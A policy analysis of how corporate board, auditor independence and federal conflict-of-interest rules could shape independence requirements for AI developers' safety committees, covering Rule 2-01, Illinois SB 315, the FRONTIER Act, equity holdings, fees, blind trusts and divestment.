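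Managers can also adapt to an independent board by building closer ties with other executives. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their executives, partly through new appointments. This did not happen at companies where the chief executive gained social ties to the independent directors. A developer that could not influence its safety committee might similarly put a loyal manager in charge of the tests the committee relies on.

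Independent directors may also lack the time to monitor management. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) found that boards on which most outside directors held three or more directorships were no more likely to dismiss a poor performer than boards dominated by insiders, even when the busy directors were independent. A limit on other posts is among the easiest rules to write, but it shrinks an already small pool of experts.

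### How often boards refuse

Board meetings are private, so most researchers infer what happens in them from later events. For *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach instead read the minutes of meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. An NBER summary of the research, also titled *What Do Boards Really Do?*, gives the number of companies as nine, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009.

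Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report that boards disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of the issues they discussed, asked for more information on 8%, and took some initiative of their own on 8.1%. The boards did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, so they were often active even though they rarely disagreed with the chief executive.

Independent directors who rarely reject proposals may still restrain management. A chief executive who expects a refusal may fix the proposal first or never bring it, and people may settle disagreements privately before the meeting. State-linked companies in one country may also behave differently from a Californian AI developer. A regulator therefore could not judge a safety committee by counting the releases it had stopped. A committee that had never stopped one might approve whatever it receives, or its developer might have learned to send it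 only models that were ready.

On 99% of issues, management gave the board only a single option, which may be the most useful finding for a drafter. A safety committee that sees only a plan to launch on Monday must either approve it or confront management. A statute could require the developer to present at least one worked-out alternative, such as a launch six weeks later with the weakness fixed, or an immediate launch to a few hundred vetted customers. Members could then choose a more cautious plan without having to devise it themselves.

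Directors who foresee trouble may also leave quietly. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* that after outside directors left unexpectedly, companies did worse and were more likely to restate their earnings or face a securities fraud suit. Some directors probably expected these problems and left to protect their reputations; the departures themselves probably did not cause most of them. A financially independent overseer can afford to resign, but the committee then loses its most worried member. Requiring departing members to give a regulator their reasons in writing would at least preserve the warning.

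### Banks before and during the 2008 crisis

All the results so far concern profits, pay, dismissals and honest accounting, where independent directors protect shareholders from managers. But managers and shareholders may both want a risky release, so a director who is strict about bonuses may still be lax about the risk that a model helps someone make a pathogen. Statistical studies of ordinary companies can't rule this out, because their data contain few disasters of that kind.

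Banks are a closer comparison. Their shareholders keep the profit when a gamble succeeds, but lenders, deposit insurers and taxpayers may have to cover much of the loss when one fails badly.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, found that among 296 financial firms in 30 countries, those with more independent boards had worse stock returns during the crisis. They attribute this to those firms raising more new equity. Selling new shares when prices are low dilutes existing shareholders, but it gives the bank a thicker cushion against losses and makes its lenders safer. On this explanation, the worse returns reflect a transfer of wealth from shareholders to lenders rather than a failure of independence.

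A study of stock returns alone would have rated these boards worse for something the public probably wanted. This doesn't prove that independent directors look after outsiders, because they may have been protecting their own reputations or giving in to regulators, and firms in deeper trouble may have had no choice. But it does show that a result about shareholder returns can lead to the wrong conclusion about a committee whose purpose is to protect other people.

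Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did much worse during it. By contrast, they found in the paper's 2010 version that banks with a larger share of independent directors had lower risk by market-based measures.

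The experts may have supported complicated investments because they understood them and expected shareholders to profit. Or banks already planning such investments may have recruited directors who understood them. The study cannot fully separate the two explanations. Neither justifies filling a safety committee with people who know nothing about models, since Duchin and colleagues found that poorly informed outsiders can do harm. The banks' experts were serving shareholders, and their knowledge helped them do so. A statute that requires technical expertise should also specify whom the experts serve, for example by giving members a duty to put public safety ahead of the developer's returns.

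The most encouraging evidence from banks concerns the staff below the board. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, used hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organized their risk management to score how strong and independent the risk managers were. Banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed. From 2000 to 2008, a higher score went with lower risk, even after Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for lasting differences between banks. The published version, which covers 1995 to 2010, also found that high-scoring banks had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis.

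Controlling for lasting differences between banks accounts for a bank that has always been cautious, but not fully for one that became cautious in 2004 and then both strengthened its risk staff and cut its risks. These banks also mostly chose their own arrangements. A bank that sets up a risk committee only because the law requires it may treat the committee as a nuisance. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises this possibility about the requirements Congress imposed after the crisis.

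Ellul (2015) argues in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that ordinary board structures may be unable to restrain risk at banks without a strong and independent risk staff. At an AI developer, the equivalent staff run the dangerous-capability tests and write up the results. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of testing for an unwelcome report, the committee may never learn that testing found 4 dangerous answers. A statute could have the head of testing report directly to the safety committee and require the committee's consent before the developer dismisses that person or cuts their pay.

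## Auditor independence rules as a stricter model

Outsiders must trust a safety committee's verdict because they cannot see the test results behind it. They rely in the same way on a company's auditor, an outside accounting firm that checks the annual accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. American law holds auditors to tighter independence rules than it does directors.

Directors also advise the chief executive and help set strategy, and they may do both better if they know the business and own part of it. An auditor's main role is to give others a reason to believe the accounts. A lender cannot go through the company's invoices, so if she suspects that the auditor favors the client, she has little reason to rely on the audit opinion, even when it is correct. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes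 ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. The Court said this role requires total independence from the client.

### The reasonable investor and the single share

Rule 2-01 of the SEC's Regulation S-X (2021) sets out when an auditor counts as independent. Like the stock exchanges' rules, it combines a catch-all standard with bright-line tests. An auditor fails the catch-all standard if they are not in fact "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are not. A fair auditor can therefore still fail because of how a relationship looks.

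The SEC, and not the company's board, has the final word on the catch-all, and it encourages companies and auditors to ask its staff before they enter a doubtful relationship. The SEC first considers whether the relationship

- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest,
- has the auditor checking their own work,
- makes the auditor act as the client's manager or employee, or
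- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The exchange tests have no general rule against checking one's own work. At an AI developer, such a rule would disqualify a researcher who designed the filter that let through the 4 dangerous answers, even if the developer had never paid them.

The investment tests are also much stricter for auditors than for directors. An auditor may not own any shares, bonds or options in a client, and neither may their spouse, partner or dependents. Both exchanges would let a board call the director with $1.5 billion of Anthropic stock independent, but that director would fail the auditor test, as would someone with $500 of the stock.

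Indirect investments count only if they are material. An auditor may own up to 5% of a diversified mutual fund that holds the client's shares, so an ordinary index fund is allowed. But if a fund is not diversified and has at least 20% of its money in the client, the rule treats the auditor's stake in the fund as a direct investment. A specialist AI fund could easily meet both conditions. Shares in a cloud company that has invested in the client also disqualify the auditor if that investment is material to the cloud company and gives it significant influence over the client. Anyone who inherits shares or receives them as an unsolicited gift must sell them within 30 days of knowing about them and being able to sell them.

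The rule also forbids direct business relationships with the client, and indirect ones that are material. The ban covers relationships with directors and officers who can affect the client's decisions, and with owners who have significant influence. Auditors may still buy the client's products as ordinary consumers. Under the same rule, a safety committee member would be allowed to subscribe to the developer's chatbot but not to enter a joint venture with its chief executive.

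### Other services and fees

Rule 2-01 bans ten kinds of service to an audit client. An audit firm may not keep the client's books, design its financial software, value its assets, do its actuarial work or run its internal audit, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the firm will not have to audit the results. It also may not act as a manager, recruit executives, deal in the client's securities, provide legal services or appear as the client's expert in a dispute. The client's audit committee must approve most other services in advance.

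Several of these services have close equivalents at an AI developer. A testing firm might write the developer's safety framework and later assess whether it works, help hire the head of safety, or testify for the developer before a legislature. Each would give the firm a reason to defend what it is supposed to examine.

The rules also forbid contingent fees, which depend on a finding or result. A firm could not charge a client $2 million for a clean opinion and $1 million otherwise. A fixed fee can also compromise an auditor if the client is slow to pay it. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* warns that large fees left unpaid for a long time may appear to give the auditor a direct interest in how well the client does. A statute could guard against this by requiring the developer to pay committee members' fees in advance into an account the developer does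 not control.

### Whom the rules cover

An audit firm may have thousands of employees, so the SEC had to decide whose investments to restrict. Its "covered persons" include everyone on the audit team and everyone who supervises them, up to the firm's chief executive. They also include partners and managers who provide ten or more hours of other services to the client, and every partner in the office where the lead partner mainly works. A partner in that office therefore cannot own the client's shares, even if they have never seen its accounts, but a junior employee in another city can.

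The rule on employment covers a wider family that includes parents, siblings and adult children. A close relative of a covered person may not hold a job at the client with more than minimal influence over its accounting records. The director married to the developer's researcher passes the exchange tests, but would fail under a safety statute that followed this approach if the researcher had more than minimal influence over the developer's test results.

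An audit firm does not lose its independence over one person's breach if the person did not know of it, corrected it promptly and worked under an adequate system of controls. The largest firms need an automated system to track their partners' and managers' investments, and must immediately remove from a client's audit anyone who is negotiating for a job with that client.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley additions

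Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from Enron, and some Andersen staff had moved to jobs at Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 addressed such ties, and the SEC wrote the new requirements into Rule 2-01 in 2003.

Auditor independence rules also impose a cooling-off period on members of the audit team who want a post with influence over the client's accounts, such as chief financial officer, controller or director. The wait is usually described as one year, but it can last longer because the SEC counts the year backward from the start of an annual audit. Suppose a company's financial year ends in December and it files its annual report each February. Someone who leaves the audit team in March 2026 has already worked in the 2026 audit cycle, so they cannot take such a post until 2028. If they take it sooner, the audit firm is no longer independent of the client,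 which gives both the firm and the client a reason to enforce the wait. The rule exempts junior staff who spent ten hours or less on the audit, and the audit committee can allow an exception in an emergency.

The other addition is that partners must rotate. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work may serve five years in a row, and must then stay away from both roles at that client for five years. Other important partners may serve seven years and must then take two off. The firm can keep the client indefinitely.

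Small audit firms may not have another partner to take over. Firms with fewer than five listed clients and fewer than ten partners are exempt from rotation if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, reviews each affected audit at least every three years. Where qualified people are scarce, a statute on safety committees could similarly let an expert stay longer in exchange for closer outside review.

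### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Rule 2-01 has changed little since 2020, when the SEC adopted amendments that made modest exceptions, for instance for student loans that predate a person's work on the audit. In May 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said that the PCAOB did not need its own independence rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). The PCAOB adopted its rules as a temporary measure more than twenty years ago, and they partly overlap with the SEC's. The PCAOB's staff is preparing a proposal for early 2027, according to its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page.

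SEC Chief Accountant Hohl has denied that the SEC wants to weaken auditor independence. Ho (2026) reports in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* that the SEC is updating its guidance partly because private equity firms are buying into accounting firms. Hohl also described hearing from an audit committee whose company had no choice of auditor because the independence rules excluded the alternatives. Large multinational companies can use only a few firms, so strict rules can leave them with one eligible auditor or none. Safety committees may face the same problem sooner, since there are far fewer experts on frontier models than accountants.

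### Whether rotation and service bans improve audits

The evidence on rotation is mixed. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used PCAOB data on a large group of American companies and found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. But *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that Chinese auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first.

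The Chinese data include corrections made before the accounts were published, which measure an auditor's firmness more directly than the published accounts do. The extra corrections in a partner's last year also suggest that partners become more careful when they know somebody else will soon read their files. A safety committee could get some of this benefit without losing its experts by regularly having an outsider review its past decisions.

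Studies of the non-audit services that auditors sell to their clients don't agree either. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from them were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies were no more likely to have to correct their published accounts if their auditor had designed their financial systems or done their internal audit work, both of which are now banned. Companies that had bought tax advice from their auditor were less likely to have to make corrections.

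All three studies are correlational, and companies with complicated finances may both buy more services and make more mistakes. The case for the bans depends more on outsiders' trust than on any proven improvement in audits. Trust is a reasonable basis for a rule about a safety committee, because the committee's approval is meant to reassure the public, but a legislature should not expect such bans to make members noticeably stricter.

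Rules also do little if firms ignore them. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) criticizes the SEC for adjusting details in 2020 without considering whether firms were complying with the existing rules.

### The client still pays

Rule 2-01 forbids an auditor to own even one share of a client but lets the client pay the auditor millions of dollars a year. An audit firm that is too strict may lose the client, and the partner in charge may lose much of their standing in the firm. Critics have long argued that this financial pressure threatens independence more than all the ties the rule forbids.

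The best evidence for stricter auditor independence rules comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people remeasure some of the readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

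The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot separate the effect of the central fund from that of the repeat measurements. Audit firms in the United States also have more reputation to lose than small environmental consultants. But the experiment was a randomized trial of the payment system itself, which makes it stronger evidence than the studies of rotation and other services.

Defenders of the American system reply that management no longer chooses the auditor. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee, whose members must all be independent directors, has appointed the auditor and set the fee. Defenders also point out that the PCAOB inspects audit firms and can punish them. Some evidence supports inspection. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors who were open to PCAOB inspection with those in countries that kept the inspectors out, and found that the first group was more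 likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls.

A change of policy can make inspection lighter, though. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it adopted amendments easing the quality control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The amendments take effect on December 15.

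The first reply also works less well for AI safety than for accounts. Shareholders want accurate accounts, so an audit committee that serves them has a reason to hire a strict auditor. But even a fully independent board may prefer a lenient safety assessor. A public authority could choose the assessor instead, or assign assessors from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all developers.

### Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

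Lawmakers have begun to apply the auditor model to AI companies. Under Illinois's SB 315, yearly outside audits will check whether large developers comply with its rules on safety frameworks and transparency. SB 315 forbids developers to use an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party", or to make any payment depend on the audit's results.

The act does not define a financial interest. The term presumably covers shares, but it is unclear whether it covers a large consulting contract. The ban applies to the developer and the audit organization, and does not mention the organization's staff or their families. If the lead auditor's spouse owned $2 million of the developer's stock, the report would have to disclose the conflict, but the act would not clearly stop the audit. The act does not list banned services, make auditors wait before joining the developer, or require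 auditors to rotate. It does require audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which might bring in some of the accounting profession's rules on independence.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, repeats the Illinois clause almost word for word for its own yearly audit. It would also require the biggest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization." This organization would assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer follows its own framework. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

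To get a license, the organization must have "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is broader than the Illinois test because it covers ties to rivals as well as to the developer under review. Taken literally, it would also exclude any organization that depends on developers' fees, even though developers hire these organizations under the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to resolve this in regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, due within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary could also revoke the license of an organization that lost its independence. Congress's audit office would report each year on how independent the organizations were.

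| | Rule 2-01 (accounts) | Illinois SB 315 (AI auditors) | FRONTIER Act (AI verifiers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | Banned for the firm, covered staff and their immediate families | Banned for the audit organization; staff conflicts disclosed | Left to regulations |
| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Left to regulations |
| Other services to the client | Ten kinds banned | No specific rule | Left to regulations |
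| Moving to the client | About a one-year wait for senior finance posts | No rule | Left to regulations |
| Rotation | Lead partner after five years | No rule | Left to regulations |
| Who hires | The client's audit committee | The developer | The developer |
| Who oversees the reviewer | PCAOB and SEC | No dedicated inspector | Under Secretary, through licensing |

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI auditing. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 315 among the laws this provision targets. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the definition of independence for verifiers would depend mostly on one official's regulations, which a later administration could loosen without a vote in Congress.

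### Which rules suit an individual member

Most of the bans on personal ties would work for safety committee members with little change. A statute could forbid members and their households to own shares in the developer, except through diversified funds, and forbid pay that depends on a decision. It could also bar members from judging their own work, advocating for the developer or doing business with its executives. The catch-all standard could refer to a reasonable member of the public instead of a reasonable investor. The statute would not need a long list of banned services, because a total ban on other fees, like the one for audit committee members, is simpler and covers more.

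Rule 2-01 is more lenient toward people who move from the client to the audit firm. They may join at once, but may not take part in or influence an audit of any period in which they worked for the client. A safety committee could admit a former employee and require recusal on models they helped build. This is harder when each model builds on the last, since the former employee might have to sit out every important vote.

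The rules on offices, supervisors and ten-hour thresholds make sense only for a firm. So does the leniency toward a firm whose employee breaks a rule unknowingly, because the firm can assign someone else the next day. A committee of five that loses a member just before a release decision cannot do this, so a statute would need to provide substitutes whom the regulator has already checked. Rotation also affects a committee differently, because a departing member takes away much of what they have learned about the developer's models, whereas an audit firm keeps the files and the colleagues who know the client when a partner rotates off.

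## Equity, pay, divestment and blind trusts

A safety committee would need more than the auditors' ban on owning a client's shares, because AI developers also reward people in ways that a ban on "shares" might not cover. In addition, many qualified candidates have holdings they cannot easily sell.

### Forms of equity and pay

Vested shares belong to the holder outright, so an employee keeps them after leaving. Unvested shares are ones the company has promised but the holder has not yet earned, usually because they must first stay for some years. A committee member who loses their seat might also lose their unvested shares.

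An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the fixed price and the current share price are both $100, the holder gains $50 per share if the price rises to $150, but loses only the value of the option if it falls to $50. A shareholder would lose $50 per share in that fall, so options make risk-taking more attractive than shares do. Some private companies grant profit units instead of shares. These entitle the holder to part of the company's profits or growth above a set level, and can have a similar effect.

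A member may also own part of a developer through a venture fund, which pools investors' money to buy stakes in young companies. Most investors in the fund are limited partners, who do not choose the investments and often cannot withdraw their money for years. The partners who run the fund also receive a share of its profits, so their earnings may depend on a single successful developer.

Compute credits give free or discounted use of a developer's models or computers. A university laboratory might depend on $400,000 of credits a year for its research, even though its director receives no money personally. Federal ethics rules sensibly allow a similar benefit. An official can belong to an airline's frequent flier program and still act on a matter affecting the airline, as long as the program is open to the public. A statute could likewise allow credits that a developer offers to all laboratories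 on published terms, and disqualify a member whose laboratory negotiated its own terms.

A member's equity can be worth far more than everything else they earn. A stake of 0.01% in a developer worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it listed, is worth $150 million. If the committee pays $300,000 a year, that stake equals 500 years of fees. If a vote for delay lowered the share price by 2%, the member would lose $3 million, or ten years of fees.

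At this scale, a dollar limit is safer than a percentage limit, which can allow enormous holdings. For example, a 10% stake, the audit committee rule's threshold for control, would be worth $150 billion at this developer.

### Paying members in stock

Many companies pay their directors partly in shares, so that waste by management costs the directors money too. A director paid only a flat fee may find it easier to stay on good terms with the chief executive than to object. This is a good argument for paying directors in shares if the board's purpose is to protect shareholders.

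Owning stock can give a committee member a financial reason to approve a dangerous release. Supporters of equity could argue that it also encourages safety, since a disaster would ruin shareholders too, but the risk of that loss may be too small to deter the member. Suppose a release would raise the developer's value by 2% if all went well, but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that killed 10,000 people and made the shares worthless. A member with $150 million of stock would likely gain about $3 million, about twenty times the average loss of $150,000 from the risk of disaster. On financial grounds, the member should vote for release, even though it would kill ten people on average.

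These numbers are invented, but the problem would remain if they were moderately different, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Requiring members to keep their shares for five years after leaving would make them care more about problems that develop slowly, but would not raise the most they could lose.

Young companies also pay in stock because they are short of cash. That reason is weak for the large developers that the state AI laws regulate most strictly. The case for paying safety committee members in cash is much stronger than the case for paying them in stock.

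### The fee

A flat fee does not reward a particular vote, but a member can come to depend on it. A professor who earned $150,000 from a university and $300,000 from the committee would lose two-thirds of her income if she lost her seat, while a retired founder with $50 million would hardly notice losing the same fee.

Cutting the fee to $20,000 would make the professor less dependent, but it would also favor rich candidates, some of whom made their money in technology. Others would need a second job, which might create new conflicts of interest. A reasonable compromise is to pay what a senior expert would earn elsewhere for the same hours, and to have a regulator set the amount so that the developer can't raise it for a friendly committee or cut it for a strict one.

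A drafter could borrow two federal rules on salaries. The first lets officials act despite a financial interest in their own government salary, but bars them from making decisions that affect their salary individually. Safety committee members should not set their own fees either. The second forbids most officials to accept extra salary from outside the government for their official work. A similar clause would stop an investor or donor from topping up a low committee fee.

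### The federal conflict-of-interest crime

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an official of the executive branch to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice or a recommendation can count as taking part. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a general partner count as the official's own. The same applies to the interests of an organization that employs the official or has the official on its board, and of anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job.

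*Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the matter to have a direct and predictable effect on the interest, regardless of the amount of money at stake. A vote on whether to launch a model would be a particular matter, and so would a safety rule that applied only to AI developers. A change to workplace rules for every employer in the country would not, because it affects too broad a group.

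In one example from the regulations, a Justice Department attorney works on a case against a company that employs the attorney's spouse. The spouse has a fixed salary, no shares and no bonus tied to profits, and the case is unlikely to affect the spouse's job. Section 208 does not disqualify the attorney, although a separate rule on impartiality might. By the same reasoning, a researcher's fixed salary at an AI developer might not disqualify the researcher's spouse from the safety committee, but stock in the developer would.

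In another example, a university researcher advises on a heart device whose maker also pays the university to help develop a kidney device. The researcher is allowed to review the heart device, because that review will not affect the kidney contract, but not the kidney device. This distinction would be harder to apply at an AI developer, where most products and research contracts may depend on one general-purpose model.

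Section 208 lets officials own shares if they stay out of decisions that would affect the shares' value. An official in a large department can do this by leaving a matter to a colleague. But a safety committee reviews a single developer, so a member who owned shares in it would have to sit out almost every decision. Applied to a safety committee, section 208 would in practice force such members to sell their shares.

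### Small holdings and waivers

The regulations exempt holdings that are too small to matter. The limits below come from the 2009 edition and apply to the combined holdings of an official, their spouse and their minor children. The examples assume the official is deciding on the release of one developer's model, except where the table gives a general rule.

| Holding | Limit |
|---|---|
| Listed shares in the developer | $15,000 |
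| Listed shares in the developer and other affected companies, such as rivals | $25,000 in total, with no more than $15,000 in the developer |
| Listed shares, when the official is working on a general rule for AI developers | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all |
| Mutual funds that specialize in AI | $50,000 |
| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |
| Shares in a private developer, or a stake in a venture fund that owns them | No exemption for small holdings |

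The eCFR listed this part of the regulations as still in force in July 2026. The government occasionally updates the limits. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the basic limit from $5,000 to $15,000.

An official with $500 of stock in a private developer therefore has a conflict, while one with $14,000 of stock in a listed developer does not. The difference makes some sense, since private shares are harder to value and sell. Once an official knows that their listed shares have grown from $14,000 to $17,500, they must stop acting on matters that affect the developer, sell the excess or obtain a waiver. AI shares can rise quickly, so a committee member relying on a small-holding exemption would have to keep checking the price.

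A 2% fall in the share price would cost someone with $15,000 of stock only $300, which is unlikely to change a vote. But a total ban is easier to check and to explain to the public. A statute could ban all direct holdings but let the committee's decision stand if a member's spouse had forgotten about a few shares.

Section 208 also allows the official who appointed a person to grant an individual waiver if the official decides that the person's interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect their service. The section does not specify whether to compare the interest with the person's total wealth. A $10 million holding is only 1% of a $1 billion fortune, but its owner may still work hard to protect it.

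The case of David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's choice as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shows how broad a waiver can be. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own, according to Fortune (2025). He had also been a limited partner in more than 90 venture funds. A White House memorandum of March 5, 2025, cited in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, addressed his interests under section 208.

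Sacks also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. The White House had reason to want someone who knew the industry, and venture stakes are hard to sell quickly, but the people who decided whether his interests were acceptable worked for the president who had chosen him. A safety committee would have the same weakness if the developer could grant its members waivers.

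### Why a blind trust does not hide a private stake

Officials who do not want to sell everything can put assets in a qualified blind trust. They hand control to an independent bank or investment adviser, which buys and sells without telling them what it has bought. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees conflict rules in the executive branch, must approve the trustee and screen communications between the trustee and the official. The arrangement fits section 208 because the law covers only interests the official knows about.

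Suppose a committee member puts $20 million of shares in a private developer into a blind trust. The member will still know what the trust holds unless the trustee sells the shares and buys something else. But a private company's shares have no public market, and the company can often block their transfer, so the trustee may have to keep them for years.

During that time, the member still knows that a successful release will make the trust more valuable, and can estimate by how much from reports of the developer's latest valuation. The trustee's quarterly reports give only the trust's total value, but if the developer's shares make up most of the trust, that total will rise and fall with their value.

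Under the rules on trusts in the Code of Federal Regulations, section 208 continues to apply to an asset that an official puts in a blind trust until the trustee reports that the asset is gone or worth less than $1,000. An older version of the rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required assets to be free of transfer restrictions, which would have kept many private shares out of a trust. The Office of Government Ethics' *The Qualified Trust Program* says that very few such trusts have existed and that they generally do not suit people whose duties focus on a few industries, and a safety committee member's duties focus on just one company.

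Investments are not blind just because somebody else manages them. *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX* (Mollman) describes a disclosure of 751 transactions that President Trump made in September 2026, including purchases of up to $380,000 of Nvidia shares. The White House said that independent institutions choose the investments and that the president cannot influence them. The disclosure does not show that he directed any trade, but it names the securities, so he could read what he owned.

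Before the developer goes public, a member with private shares could give them away, or sell them if the developer runs a sale for its shareholders. The developer could also buy them at a price set before the appointment and pay in fixed installments. In a rough parallel from the federal regulations, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency may monitor a large waste company that owes him a fixed pension of $500 a month, because the monitoring is unlikely to affect the company's ability to pay. Fixed installments similarly would not grow with the developer's share price, but they would still create a conflict if the developer were close to bankruptcy.

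### What changes after a listing

Once a developer lists its shares, the trustee can find buyers on any trading day. But existing shareholders often agree not to sell for some months after a listing, and a trustee who takes over the shares may be bound by that agreement. During that time, the member's conflict may become more vivid because the share price is public.

When the restriction ends, the trustee can sell the developer's shares, and the trust starts to become blind as new assets replace them. A member who sells shares directly may commit insider trading if they have seen alarming test results that are not yet public. A trustee who does not know about the results avoids this problem and can sell at any time.

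A safety statute should forbid the trustee of a blind trust from later buying shares in the same developer, since the federal conflict rules do not apply to assets the trustee adds. The federal rules also forbid officials from putting assets they may not legally hold into a blind trust. If a safety statute followed that approach and banned shares in the developer, members would have to sell their shares and could not put them in a trust instead. After the developer is listed, a direct sale is cheaper and simpler for most people anyway, provided they sell before they see any test results.

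### Deferring the tax on a sale

Selling shares can lead to a large tax bill. At a 20% tax rate, someone who bought shares for $1 million and sold them for $10 million would owe $1.8 million on the $9 million gain. Section 1043 of the tax code lets federal officials defer this tax.

The official must get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics before selling. After the sale, they have 60 days to put the proceeds into government bonds or approved diversified funds, according to the U.S. Code (2015). If the official in this example reinvests all $10 million, they owe nothing on the gain until they sell the new investments. If they reinvest only $8 million, they owe tax now on $2 million of the gain. The Code of Federal Regulations says that reducing the tax burden helps the government attract and keep highly qualified people.

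AI specialists have used this route. The Office of Government Ethics lists a 2024 certificate of divestiture for Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and a 2025 certificate for Peter Cihon, an AI policy researcher. Both were at the Commerce Department, which houses the government's institute for testing AI models. The register does not list the assets, but the office issues a certificate only if it finds a sale reasonably necessary to avoid a conflict of interest or if a congressional committee has asked for the sale.

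The deferral excludes special government employees, who serve the government for no more than 130 days in a year. Sacks had that status, as the Office of Senator Warren (2025) pointed out, so he would not have qualified. Members of a private developer's safety committee would not qualify either, since they do not work for the government. Congress could extend the deferral to them, as it did to federal judges in 2006, but a state could defer only its own tax.

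Extending the deferral would help people who are already wealthy, which some voters would dislike. But it would cost the government little, because committees have few members and the tax would still be due later. It would also remove a fair objection to a strict ban, that an expert should not have to pay nearly $2 million to take a part-time job.

### Rivals, suppliers and the rest of the industry

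A member who owns shares in a rival may gain by blocking a release. Federal regulations cover this possibility. In one example, a member of a government drug committee owns $20,000 of stock in Mega Drug, which makes the only lung cancer drug similar to one that Alpha Drug wants approved. Approval would reduce Mega's sales. The member may still take part, because the holding is below the $25,000 limit for companies that are affected but not directly involved. With $30,000 of Mega stock, the member would need a waiver.

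Owning shares in a rival could influence a member's vote on an AI model in either direction. A six-week delay could send customers to the rival, but news that the model gave 4 dangerous answers in 200 might frighten investors away from every developer. A member with shares in an AI chipmaker would more often gain from a release, since popular models increase demand for chips. Some companies have more than one relationship with a developer. Google develops its own models, sells computing power and has invested in Anthropic, so it can gain or lose from an Anthropic release in several ways.

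Legislators would therefore struggle to list only the holdings that create a conflict. A ban on direct holdings across the industry is simpler, and bank regulation provides a precedent. The office that supervises national banks bars certain employees from owning stock in commercial banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employee who buys $2,000 of bank stock in breach of that ban cannot rely on the $15,000 exemption.

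The main objection to requiring divestment is that so many companies now make, sell or depend on AI that a ban on owning any "AI company" could cover much of the stock market, and a careful candidate would not know what to sell. A regulator could solve this by publishing a list of the large developers, their biggest corporate investors, and their main chip and cloud suppliers. Members would have to sell any direct holdings, options or profit units in the listed companies, and any stakes in venture funds that invest in those companies.

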